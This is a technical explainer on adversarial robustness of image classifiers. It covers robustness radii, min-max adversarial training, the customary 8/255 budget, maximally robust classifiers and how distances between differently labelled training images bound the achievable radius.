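# Training classifiers for the largest robustness radius instead of a fixed perturbation budget

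## Adversarial perturbations, the robustness radius and training with a fixed budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks label ordinary pictures very accurately, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make them output the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrates this on GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, with a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation.

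The usual defence is to train the network on such perturbations, which requires choosing their maximum size before training starts. A less common approach requires the classifier to get every training example right and makes the tolerated perturbation as large as possible. Both approaches use the same few definitions.

### Scores, norms and dual norms

A classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a single score f(x) and predicts the class given by its sign. The product y·f(x) is the score margin, which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. With more classes, the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The natural counterpart of the score margin is then the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

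A score margin is not a distance, because multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction.

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each number in the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (3, −4) they give 7, 5 and 4. On an image, an ℓ∞ limit of 4 lets every pixel value change by 4 at once, whereas an ℓ1 limit of 4 caps the sum of the changes across the whole image.

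How much damage can a perturbation of a given size do? For a linear score, w·x + b, the answer is exact, because adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Take weights w = (2, −1) and a size limit of 0.1:

- In ℓ∞, both coordinates can move by the full 0.1. The best choice is δ = (0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.3.
- In ℓ1, the best choice spends everything on the heavier weight: δ = (0.1, 0), a rise of 0.2.
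- In ℓ2, the best choice points along w itself and gives 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

Each answer is the size limit times some norm of w: the ℓ1 norm (3) in the first case, the ℓ∞ norm (2) in the second, the ℓ2 norm (√5) in the third. That other norm is the dual norm, the largest change that a perturbation of size one can make to a linear score:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

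Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so changing each number by 3% of its range can shift a linear score by nearly a hundred times the average weight magnitude. In their test, a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear.

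### The robustness radius

The robustness radius of an example is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it:

$$r(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{the classifier is wrong on } (x+\delta,\, y)\}$$

A classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each predicted class. An example's robustness radius is the radius of the largest ball centered on it that fits inside its region. In two dimensions the ball is a circle for ℓ2, a square for ℓ∞ and a square standing on its corner for ℓ1, so the same example can have a different radius in each norm.

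Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use this definition under the name "margin" and set the radius to zero for examples the classifier already gets wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, measures the distance to any change of prediction, so a misclassified example can have a large radius. The two definitions agree wherever the classifier is right. Setting the radius to zero for misclassified examples is the useful choice for training, because the classifier should not be rewarded for wrong predictions that are hard to change.

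For a linear classifier with two classes the radius of a correctly classified example has a formula, the score margin divided by the dual norm of the weights:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{y\,(w\cdot x + b)}{\|w\|_*}$$

With w = (2, −1) as before and b = 0, the point x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a score of 1.5. Its radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5 in ℓ∞, about 0.67 in ℓ2 and 0.75 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ value can be checked by moving both coordinates by 0.5, to (0.5, 1), where the score is zero. Multiplying the weights by ten doesn't change these radii, because the factor cancels.

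Neural networks have no such formula. An attack that changes the network's prediction with a perturbation of size 0.02 shows that the radius is at most 0.02, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the radius is larger, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate gives a lower bound on the radius by guaranteeing that no perturbation below some size changes the prediction, though Zhao notes that this bound is often conservative.

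Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that it gets right under every perturbation of size up to ε. Equivalently, robust accuracy at ε is the share of test examples whose robustness radius exceeds ε, and clean accuracy is the share whose radius exceeds zero. Robust accuracy at a single ε is therefore one point on a curve, and gives little information about robust accuracy at other values of ε.

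Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report accuracy against particular attacks, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The public RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied to the examples the classifier still gets right after the previous one.

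### Min-max adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to minimise an average loss L, a number that falls as the score margin rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example by the worst loss that any perturbation within a budget ε can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

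The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training. In the linear case with an ℓ∞ budget, the attack has a closed form: the worst perturbation takes ε‖w‖₁ off every score margin, so logistic regression becomes the minimisation of the average of

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

For a neural network the inner problem has many local maxima, and the standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the ℓ∞ case one step of it is

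$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

Each pixel moves by α in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The earlier fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated small steps with clipping, which is PGD without the random starting point.

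Training then alternates between attack and repair. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, one round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within ε = 8 of the original, on the 0–255 pixel scale.
2. Run 7 PGD steps of size 2 against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and update the weights exactly as in ordinary training.
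4. Throw the perturbed images away. The weights have changed, so the next round needs fresh attacks.

Step 3 needs justification because the weights affect the attack as well as the loss. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In experiments, however, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, which supports the step in practice.

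Similar evidence suggests that PGD is a good enough attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Five images is a small sample, and they concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Later results also support PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap between a 40-step PGD test and AutoAttack at about one percentage point. The one-step attack worked much worse for training. At larger budgets, networks trained with it overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

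Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it had 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. Robust models have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the most robust has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Much of this gap comes from differences in architecture, but robust models still trail ordinary models of the same or a closely related design by 7.6 points on average.

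The budget ε controls this trade-off. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe the two extremes in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. At ε = 0, the min-max problem is ordinary training. When ε is large enough, any training example can be perturbed into any input, so the best classifier ignores its input and always predicts the most frequent label.

A small perturbation budget need not reduce accuracy, at least on the training set. Training data are separable for a family of classifiers if some member of the family classifies every training point correctly. Modern networks are usually overparametrised, meaning that they have far more parameters than they need to fit the training set. The smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments has 6 million parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 original training images. Such networks can typically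 fit every training label, so the data are typically separable for them. If the fitted network also leaves each training point at some positive distance from the decision boundary, it still classifies every point correctly under perturbations up to some positive ε.

### Why the budget is usually 8/255

The customary ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. This value does not come from a theory. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a principled threshold, arguing that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of the data, which is 1/255 for 8-bit images. But their experiments used far larger budgets, including 0.25 on handwritten digits, which they argued people can still read after the perturbation.

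Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255, and their public contest, the *cifar10 challenge*, set the same limit for attacks. Croce and colleagues then fixed 8/255 for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They took these values from the existing literature, on the understanding that perturbations within the budget should not change the true label. After that, papers that chose another budget could not compare their results directly with everyone else's. *SORA* (2026) still justifies 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", but uses 3/255 for greyscale medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and reports slightly lower test accuracy for robust models trained at 8/255.

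A perturbation of 8/255 usually leaves an image's true label intact, but not always. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and asked three people and GPT-4 to label them. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the raters could see. By their estimate, people would score only about 90% on the whole attacked test set. The three people were members of the research team, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure. Even so, a perfect score at this budget looks out of reach for any classifier, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

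*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives a different limit for CIFAR-10. It describes perturbations of 16 as barely detectable and puts the size at which people no longer recognise the class at about 30. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a very robust network, and they cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. The size at which a label stops making sense seems to depend on the image and on the network under attack, so no single number fits the whole dataset.

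The choice of budget matters partly because training at one budget doesn't protect equally well at others. The min-max objective contains no term for perturbations larger than ε. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained at ε = 0.3, stayed largely accurate under perturbations up to that size but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise found, using 20-step PGD attacks, that robustness did not transfer across budgets.

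Ding and colleagues call the choice of ε arbitrary and say that the model lacks robustness if ε is too small and accuracy if it is too large. They add that some images are inherently more ambiguous than others, so a single value is unlikely to be best for all of them. Faghri and colleagues return to an older definition from robust optimisation that does not fix ε in advance. Training looks for both the largest possible perturbation size and a classifier that keeps every training example correct under perturbations of that size.

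## Stating the problem: keep every training point correct and maximise the perturbation size

Faghri and colleagues take their definition from *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 book by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that remain valid when the data are slightly off. In classification, this means drawing a ball around each training input and looking for a classifier that gives the right label everywhere in every ball. A maximally robust classifier is one that allows the largest balls. For two classes, training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a family Φ of classifiers, it is a solution of

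$$\arg\max_{f\in\Phi}\;\{\varepsilon \;\mid\; y_i f(x_i+\delta) > 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The condition in the braces keeps the score margin positive on every training example under every perturbation of size up to ε.

The robustness radius makes this easier to read:

1. Take one classifier and one training example. The score margin stays positive under all perturbations up to ε exactly when the example's robustness radius is greater than ε. Zhao calls such a point ε-robust.
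2. The condition covers every training example, so ε has to be below the smallest robustness radius in the training set. That smallest value is the classifier's training radius.
3. The best classifier is therefore the one with the largest training radius:

$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{f\in\Phi}\;\min_i\; r_f(x_i,y_i)$$

The inequality in the definition is strict, so ε can get arbitrarily close to ε* but cannot equal it. A perturbation of size exactly ε* can bring some training example's score to zero, which counts as wrong. This matters when min-max training uses ε* as its budget.

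The value of ε* depends on the training data, the norm and the family of classifiers. If one family contains another, its ε* is at least as large. For example, suppose that the points −1 and 1 on a line are positive and 0 is negative. No single threshold classifies all three correctly, but a classifier with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 does, with a training radius of 0.5. Similarly, in min-max training at a fixed budget, enlarging the family cannot raise the lowest achievable worst-case loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses this to bound the worst-case loss of any family from below by the lowest value over all possible classifiers.

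### A worked example with one threshold

In a simple example, ten training points lie on a line, with one negative at 0 and nine positives at 1. Each classifier has a threshold t and labels everything above t positive and everything below it negative. For t between 0 and 1, the negative has robustness radius t and each positive has radius 1 − t. The training radius is the smaller of the two, which is largest at t = 0.5, so ε* = 0.5.

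Min-max training requires choosing a budget first. For simplicity, this comparison uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training then minimises the number of points that some perturbation within the budget can turn into errors. With a budget of 0.2, the negative is safe if t is above 0.2, and the positives are safe if t is below 0.8. Every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives no errors, so all of them are equally good solutions. The table gives the solutions for other budgets, excluding the end points of each range.

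| Budget | Best thresholds | Errors out of 10 | Training radius of the best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | above 0.2, up to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | above 0.4, up to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | 1 | from 0 to just under 0.5 |
| 0.6 | below 0.4 | 1 | from 0 to just under 0.4 |

As the budget approaches 0.5 from below, the range of best thresholds narrows to t = 0.5. At 0.5 the range becomes unbounded below, because no threshold can protect both classes and leaving one negative unprotected causes fewer errors than leaving nine positives unprotected. A threshold of −100, which labels all ten points positive, is then as good as any other solution. Raising the budget from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore weakens the guarantee. Every solution at 0.4 has a training radius above 0.4, while a solution at 0.6 may misclassify the negative even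 without a perturbation.

### How the problem differs from min-max training

In this formulation, the perturbation size is an output of training. If we train with a fixed budget of 8/255, we learn how many errors remain at 8/255, and have to train again to learn about 4/255 or 12/255. Maximising the radius gives a single value, ε*, for the whole training set, along with a classifier that attains it. We still have to choose the norm beforehand, and can't do so by comparing values of ε*, because radii in different norms are not comparable.

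The definition doesn't use a loss function either. Min-max training needs one, and its solution can depend on the choice between losses such as the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), and the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)), which penalise a badly wrong score by different amounts. The constraint y·f(x + δ) > 0 depends only on the sign of the score. However, gradient descent can't work directly on a list of constraints, so any practical method has to convert them into something with a useful gradient.

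The training radius depends only on the worst point, whereas min-max training averages over points. In the threshold example, replacing the nine positives with nine thousand would leave the answer at t = 0.5. Faghri and colleagues defend this on security grounds, because an attacker needs only one wrong prediction. It also means that a claimed training radius can be refuted by one successful attack below that size on one training image, while confirming it requires a certificate for every training image.

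Sensitivity to the worst point is harmful when that point is mislabelled. If the example had an eleventh point, a positive at 0.1 that might be a labelling error, the largest training radius would drop from 0.5 to 0.05, and the maximally robust threshold would move to 0.05, next to the negative. Min-max training with a budget of 0.2 would count one unavoidable error, and t = 0.5 would remain among its best solutions. Averaging is therefore safer for data with even a few wrong labels.

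A maximally robust classifier also need not be unique, because the training radius depends only on the worst point. Suppose there are negatives at 0 and 5 and a positive at 1, and the classifier labels everything between two thresholds positive. The points at 0 and 1 limit the training radius to 0.5 and fix the lower threshold at 0.5. The upper threshold can be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 without changing the training radius, although 3 would protect the point at 5 much better than 4.5. Two maximally robust classifiers can therefore give very different protection to most of the data.

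Finally, the data must be separable, meaning that at least one classifier in the family gets every training point right. Otherwise, no ε satisfies the constraints and the problem has no solution, whereas min-max training always returns a classifier. Faghri and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation for overparametrised networks, and they note that allowing slack in the constraints brings back the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

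Their definition avoids that trade-off only on the training set. It guarantees correct labels near the training points, but they state that accuracy on new data needs separate arguments, such as assumptions about the data distribution.

### Finding the largest radius by bisection

Despite these differences, a series of min-max problems can locate ε*. Let E(ε) be the smallest share of training errors that any classifier in the family can achieve under attack with budget ε:

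$$E(\varepsilon) = \min_{f\in\Phi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i f(x_i+\delta_i)\le 0\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. This is the min-max problem with the 0-1 loss.

If ε is below ε*, some classifier in the family has a training radius above ε. No perturbation of size up to ε can make it misclassify a training point, so E(ε) = 0. If ε is ε* or more, every classifier has at least one training point with radius at most ε, so E(ε) is at least 1/n. In the threshold example, E(ε) jumps from 0 to 10% at ε = 0.5.

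For linear classifiers and the ℓ2 norm, *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) proves the corresponding result. It allows each training point its own perturbation size, so that points with larger expected perturbations end up farther from the boundary. When all the sizes equal ε, a classifier that withstands them exists if and only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{\|w_M\|_2}$$

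Here w_M is the weight vector of the classifier whose boundary is farthest from its nearest training point, scaled so that this point has a score margin of 1. In the threshold example, that classifier is f(x) = 2x − 1, with scores of −1 and 1 at the two locations. Its weight is 2, and the largest radius is 1/2.

A search can exploit the jump:

1. Start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound that is certainly too large.
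2. Solve the min-max problem with the budget halfway between them.
3. If the error is zero, make this budget the new lower bound and keep the classifier. Otherwise make it the new upper bound.
4. Repeat until the bounds are close enough.

Each round halves the gap between the bounds, so five rounds starting from 0 and 32/255 bring them within 1/255 of each other. If every round solves its problem exactly, the last classifier kept has a training radius above the lower bound. That radius falls short of ε* by at most the remaining gap, even if no round tests ε* itself.

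With neural networks, neither part of step 2 is exact. If the attack misses a perturbation that works, the measured error may be zero when the true error isn't, and the lower bound is then too high. If the training is poor, errors remain even though a better classifier in the family would have none, and the upper bound is then too low. Bisection can't recover from either mistake, because it never returns to the half of the interval it discarded.

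Poor training is a real concern. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes the smallest possible 0-1 loss on image data for a range of ℓ2 budgets and compares it with a robustly trained classifier's loss under PGD on the same data. Robust training converged to a useful classifier only up to a certain budget, and even within that range its loss stayed above the minimum. An upper bound found by bisection on a neural network therefore mostly reflects the training method and doesn't show that the family contains no better classifier.

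The search also multiplies the computation needed for adversarial training, which is already heavy. In experiments with linear models, Faghri and colleagues found that adversarial training produced the maximally robust classifier only if its budget was the largest radius. They did not know that radius in advance, so they had to train several models to find it. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, the highest robust accuracy at a given test budget came from training at the same budget.

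### Average loss and the largest radius

The bisection argument used the 0-1 loss, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives no useful gradient. In practice, min-max training minimises the average of a smooth loss instead. Faghri and colleagues argue that, because of this averaging, training may not produce a maximally robust classifier even when the budget is set to ε*.

Their argument compares two classifiers under attack. The first is right on all n training points, but only just, with a worst-case score margin of c₁ on each. The other is confidently right on n − 1 points, with a margin of c₂, and wrong on one. If the loss at margin z is ζ(z), the classifier with the error can have a loss on its bad point as large as

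$$n\,\zeta(c_1) - (n-1)\,\zeta(c_2)$$

before its average is any worse.

An example with ten training points and the logistic loss shows how large this allowance is. If a classifier has a worst-case score margin of 0.1 on every point, each point has a loss of log(1 + exp(−0.1)) = 0.644, and the total is 6.44. If a second classifier has a margin of 3 on nine points, each of those has a loss of only 0.049, and together they contribute 0.44. The second classifier can then have a loss of 6.00 on the last point, which corresponds to a margin of about −6.0, and still have the same average loss as the first, although it is badly wrong on a tenth of its training data. If that margin were −5, its total loss would be 5.44, and minimising the average would select it over the first. The first classifier has the larger training radius, however, because its radius is above the budget and the second's is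 not.

The argument holds only if the smallest achievable loss isn't zero. Otherwise, the all-correct classifier can lower its loss by scaling up its scores. Multiplying them by 50 turns every margin of 0.1 into a margin of 5 and cuts the total loss from 6.44 to 0.07. The same scaling doesn't help the classifier with the error, because the margin on its misclassified point goes from −6 to −300.

Whether the condition holds depends on the budget. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows how for linear classifiers with the exponential loss. When the budget is below the largest radius, the worst-case loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights reach zero. Above it, the loss has a unique finite minimiser, which is the same classifier that ordinary training would give with a suitable penalty on the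 size of the weights.

The reasoning carries over to any family with continuous scores that allows rescaling:

- If the budget is below ε*, some classifier keeps all its worst-case margins positive. Scaling its scores up sends the loss to zero, and the condition fails.
- If the budget is ε* or more, every classifier has a training point with a worst-case margin of zero or less. With the logistic loss, that point alone costs at least log 2, or 0.69, and the condition holds.

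So the argument has a small problem as Faghri and colleagues state it. They set the budget to ε* and assume that one classifier still has positive margins everywhere. If rescaling is possible, no such classifier can exist when the minimum loss is non-zero. The conclusion still holds because the comparison works equally well with a worst-case margin of zero.

The threshold example confirms this. Give the classifier the score f(x) = w(x − t), where w is positive and controls how steeply the score rises, and train with the logistic loss at a budget of exactly 0.5. Each positive then has a worst-case margin of u = w(0.5 − t), and the negative has −u. The total loss is

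$$9\log(1+e^{-u}) + \log(1+e^{u})$$

The maximally robust threshold, t = 0.5, makes u zero and gives a loss of 6.93. The minimum loss is 3.25, at u = log 9, or about 2.2. Many classifiers reach it. One has slope 10 and threshold 0.28, so its training radius is 0.28. Another has slope 2 and threshold −0.6, and it misclassifies the negative point even without an attack. These two classifiers have the same average loss, which is lower than that of the classifier with the largest radius.

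A slightly smaller budget avoids the problem in principle. At 0.49, the loss can approach zero, and any classifier with a total loss below log 2 (about 0.69) must classify every training point correctly under attack, which puts t between 0.49 and 0.51. More generally, if the total worst-case logistic loss over the training set is below log 2, the training radius exceeds the budget, provided that the attack found the worst perturbations. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the ten margins of 0.1 show.

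The test is strict on a large dataset, requiring an average loss below 0.000014 for 50,000 images. If training stops well before the loss gets that low, or a weight penalty keeps the scores small, an error can remain even at a budget below ε*, for the same reason as in the ten-point example. So the argument applies more widely in practice than its condition suggests.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different repair, which changes the loss inside the attack. It starts from the 0-1 min-max problem and objects that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy (the usual extension of the logistic loss to several classes) need not cause an error even when another perturbation would. Its example is a linear classifier with three classes and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the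 true class ahead, with scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, while another of the same size puts a wrong class ahead by 0.57 to 0.43. The proposed attack therefore maximises the highest wrong score minus the true score, and training then minimises cross-entropy on the result. The game is "non-zero-sum" because the attacker and the defender have different objectives. With two classes the change makes no difference, because the loss rises exactly when the score margin falls. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method largely removed robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last one with standard adversarial training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with the new method. The method needs much more computation, since the attack runs once for each wrong class. It also does not look for the largest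 radius, because ε is still fixed in advance and the outer loss is still an average.

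## Checking whether the training data allow it

The training set limits how large the training radius can be. We can compute this limit before training, using only the inputs, their labels and a choice of norm. The calculation also shows whether any classifier could get every training point right.

### The closest pair sets the limit

Take two training inputs with different labels, at a distance d from each other. The point halfway between them is d/2 from both. A classifier gives this midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, so at least one of them has a robustness radius of d/2 or less. Nothing here depends on the type of classifier, the norm or the number of classes. The closest pair gives the lowest limit:

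$$\varepsilon^* \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{y_i\ne y_j}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

A very simple classifier reaches this limit. The one-nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. Let d be the distance between the closest differently labelled pair:

1. Move a training input x by a perturbation smaller than d/2. The perturbed point is less than d/2 from x.
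2. Every training input with a different label is at least d from x. By the triangle inequality, it is more than d/2 from the perturbed point.
3. The training input closest to the perturbed point therefore has the same label as x, and the prediction is correct.

Every training point thus has a radius of at least d/2, and the midpoint argument rules out a larger training radius. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves the ℓ2 version. The rule reaches the limit in another norm only if it measures distances in that norm.

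They also show that the rule provides a certificate for new inputs. If the nearest training input of the right class is at distance 3 and the nearest one of any other class is at distance 5, no perturbation smaller than half the difference, which is 1, can change the prediction.

For CIFAR-10, the check requires comparing about 1.1 billion pairs of training images with different labels, which is far less work than adversarial training. Half the smallest distance between such images is also a safe initial upper bound for the bisection search.

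### Why the family of classifiers matters

So the nearest-neighbour rule solves the problem if any classifier is allowed. To test how useful this solution is, Hagai and Weiss made 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, one for each pair of classes, and compared the rule with TRADES, a variant of min-max training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much the network's output changes within the budget. The table gives average accuracies in percent, and guessing would score 50.

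| | Nearest neighbour | TRADES, recommended settings | TRADES, tuned for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, test images | 75.1 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, training images | 100 | 61.6 | 74.6 |
| ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, test images | 58.8 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| ℓ2 attack at 1.74, test images | 53.0 | 14.1 | 27.9 |

The nearest-neighbour rule correctly classifies all attacked training images but gets a quarter of unaltered test images wrong. Its guarantee covers small balls around the training images, and most test images lie outside them. In theory this problem disappears with enough data, because each test image would have a very close neighbour of its own class, but the 10,000 training images in each of these problems are far too few.

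The nearest-neighbour rule does better in the last row, but the attack there is much stronger than the one used to train the TRADES model. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 and many others, including turning a black pixel white. RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard uses a budget of 0.5. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend the rule on raw pixels and suggest applying it to better features.

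A large training radius is therefore useful only within a family whose classifiers also predict new data well. A narrower family can have a smaller ε* and still contain the better classifier.

### Distances measured on real datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the closest pairs in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. The last two columns below follow from halving the measured distances.

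| Dataset | Budget in their experiments | Closest differently labelled training pair | Upper bound on ε* | Bound divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

All four datasets pass at these budgets, although SVHN and Restricted ImageNet pass only after a few bad examples are removed. The budget is sometimes close to the bound. Many papers use a budget of 0.3 for attacks on MNIST, where the bound is 0.369.

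Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. To show that networks can represent a suitable classifier, they trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network correctly classified 99.99% of attacked test images with perturbations of up to 0.031. Without that access, adversarial training reached 93.5% on attacked training images and only 43.5% on attacked test images. The networks are flexible enough and the images are far enough apart. However, the training radius still fell short of the budget, and most of the robustness did not carry over to new images.

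A control experiment in the same paper shows that the check is easy to pass. Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured again. The closest differently labelled pair was now 0.125 apart, so the bound was 0.063, or 16/255. A classifier could therefore fit random labels and still be robust at up to twice the usual budget. Images with thousands of pixel values are almost always far apart in ℓ∞, because a large difference in one pixel is enough to make the distance large. Passing the check means that the data do not rule out a large training radius, but it is not evidence that the labels are learnable.

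*OCCAM* (2024) found a similar pattern in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Images of different classes were typically well apart in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and this held for features computed by three networks.

Classes in tables of measurements are less reliably separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) checked 13 such datasets, and five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels. Separating the classes in these five by even a tiny distance required deleting between 3% and 32% of the examples. The check is also uninformative when every feature is 0 or 1, because any two different inputs are then exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the bound is 0.5 whatever the labels are.

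### What one bad label does

SVHN fails the check before cleaning. One image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The distance between the copies is zero, so no classifier can get both right and the problem has no solution. Another image of a 5 has a near-duplicate clearly mislabelled as a 1. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images, and the bound rose from zero to 12/255. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated images labelled both "cat" and "dog", plus two other very noisy examples.

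A wrong label can lower the bound even without an exact duplicate, because it can give two similar images different labels. Two SVHN images in the random-label experiment are only 0.012 apart. If just one of them has the wrong label, the bound for the entire dataset is 0.006, or 1.5/255. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding pair is 0.125 apart, so one wrong label there could cut the bound from 27/255 to 16/255.

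Adding examples cannot raise ε*, because it can only create closer pairs. Similarly, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that wherever labels are partly random, the nearest-neighbour rule's robustness radius shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This is hard to detect from accuracy. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy still tends to 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 90.5%.

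A sensible first step is to inspect the closest pairs of differently labelled examples, sorted by distance. If a handful of pairs are much closer than the rest, they are probably duplicates or labelling errors, and correcting or deleting them takes little work. If the distances rise gradually from near zero, the classes probably overlap, and cleaning won't help much.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, automate the deletion with a method called adversarial pruning. For a chosen radius r, it removes the fewest training points that leave all differently labelled points at least 2r apart:

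1. Draw a graph with one node per training example, and connect two examples if their labels differ and they are within 2r of each other.
2. Find the smallest set of nodes that touches every connection.
3. Delete those examples and train on the rest.

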